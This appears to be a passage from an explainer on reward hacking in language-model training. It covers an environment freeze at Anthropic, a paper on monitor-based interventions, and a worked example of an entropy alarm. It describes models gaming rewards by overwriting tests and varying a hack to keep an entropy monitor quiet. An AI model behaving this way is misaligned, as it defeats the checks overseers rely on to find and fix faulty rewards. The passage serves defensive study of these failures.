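Sometimes alarms reveal more problems than people can fix one environment at a time. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could review them, and reward hacks and misconfigurations were appearing faster than it could fix them, so in April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze it rebuilt the software and the review process. It also flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated them only after they were fixed. In a later post, Anthropic said that monitoring and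 reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

When a team can't fully close a loophole, training on easier problems may help. In the coding experiments of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions*, hacking began about 70 steps later on the easy problems than on the hard ones. The paper also warns that monitoring can't replace careful design of the environment.

Before restarting, the team should add the hack to the list of labels and measure a new baseline, because the repaired reward may change the normal entropy curve. It should also keep looking for other hacks, since OpenAI had to patch two while training the same model.

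### Why not put the alarm in the reward?

Rewarding the model for keeping its entropy high to prevent alarms changes what the model learns, but doesn't reduce the reward it can get from the hack.

Suppose an agent has four options, one of which is a hack that earns 1 point more than each of the others. With an entropy bonus of strength 0.5 on the choice itself, training converges to probabilities proportional to exp(*r*/0.5), where *r* is the option's reward. The agent then chooses the hack with probability e²/(e² + 3), or 71 percent of the time. Entropy is 1.32 bits, about two thirds of the maximum, so an alarm set at half the maximum does not go off.

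The model can also keep its entropy high by varying the hack itself, for example by overwriting the tests in several ways that have separate labels.

A low reading is useful because it can lead someone to find and fix a faulty reward. If the reward itself pushes the reading up, the fault remains but no longer shows up as a low reading. More generally, training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less reliable, as OpenAI found with its reasoning monitor.
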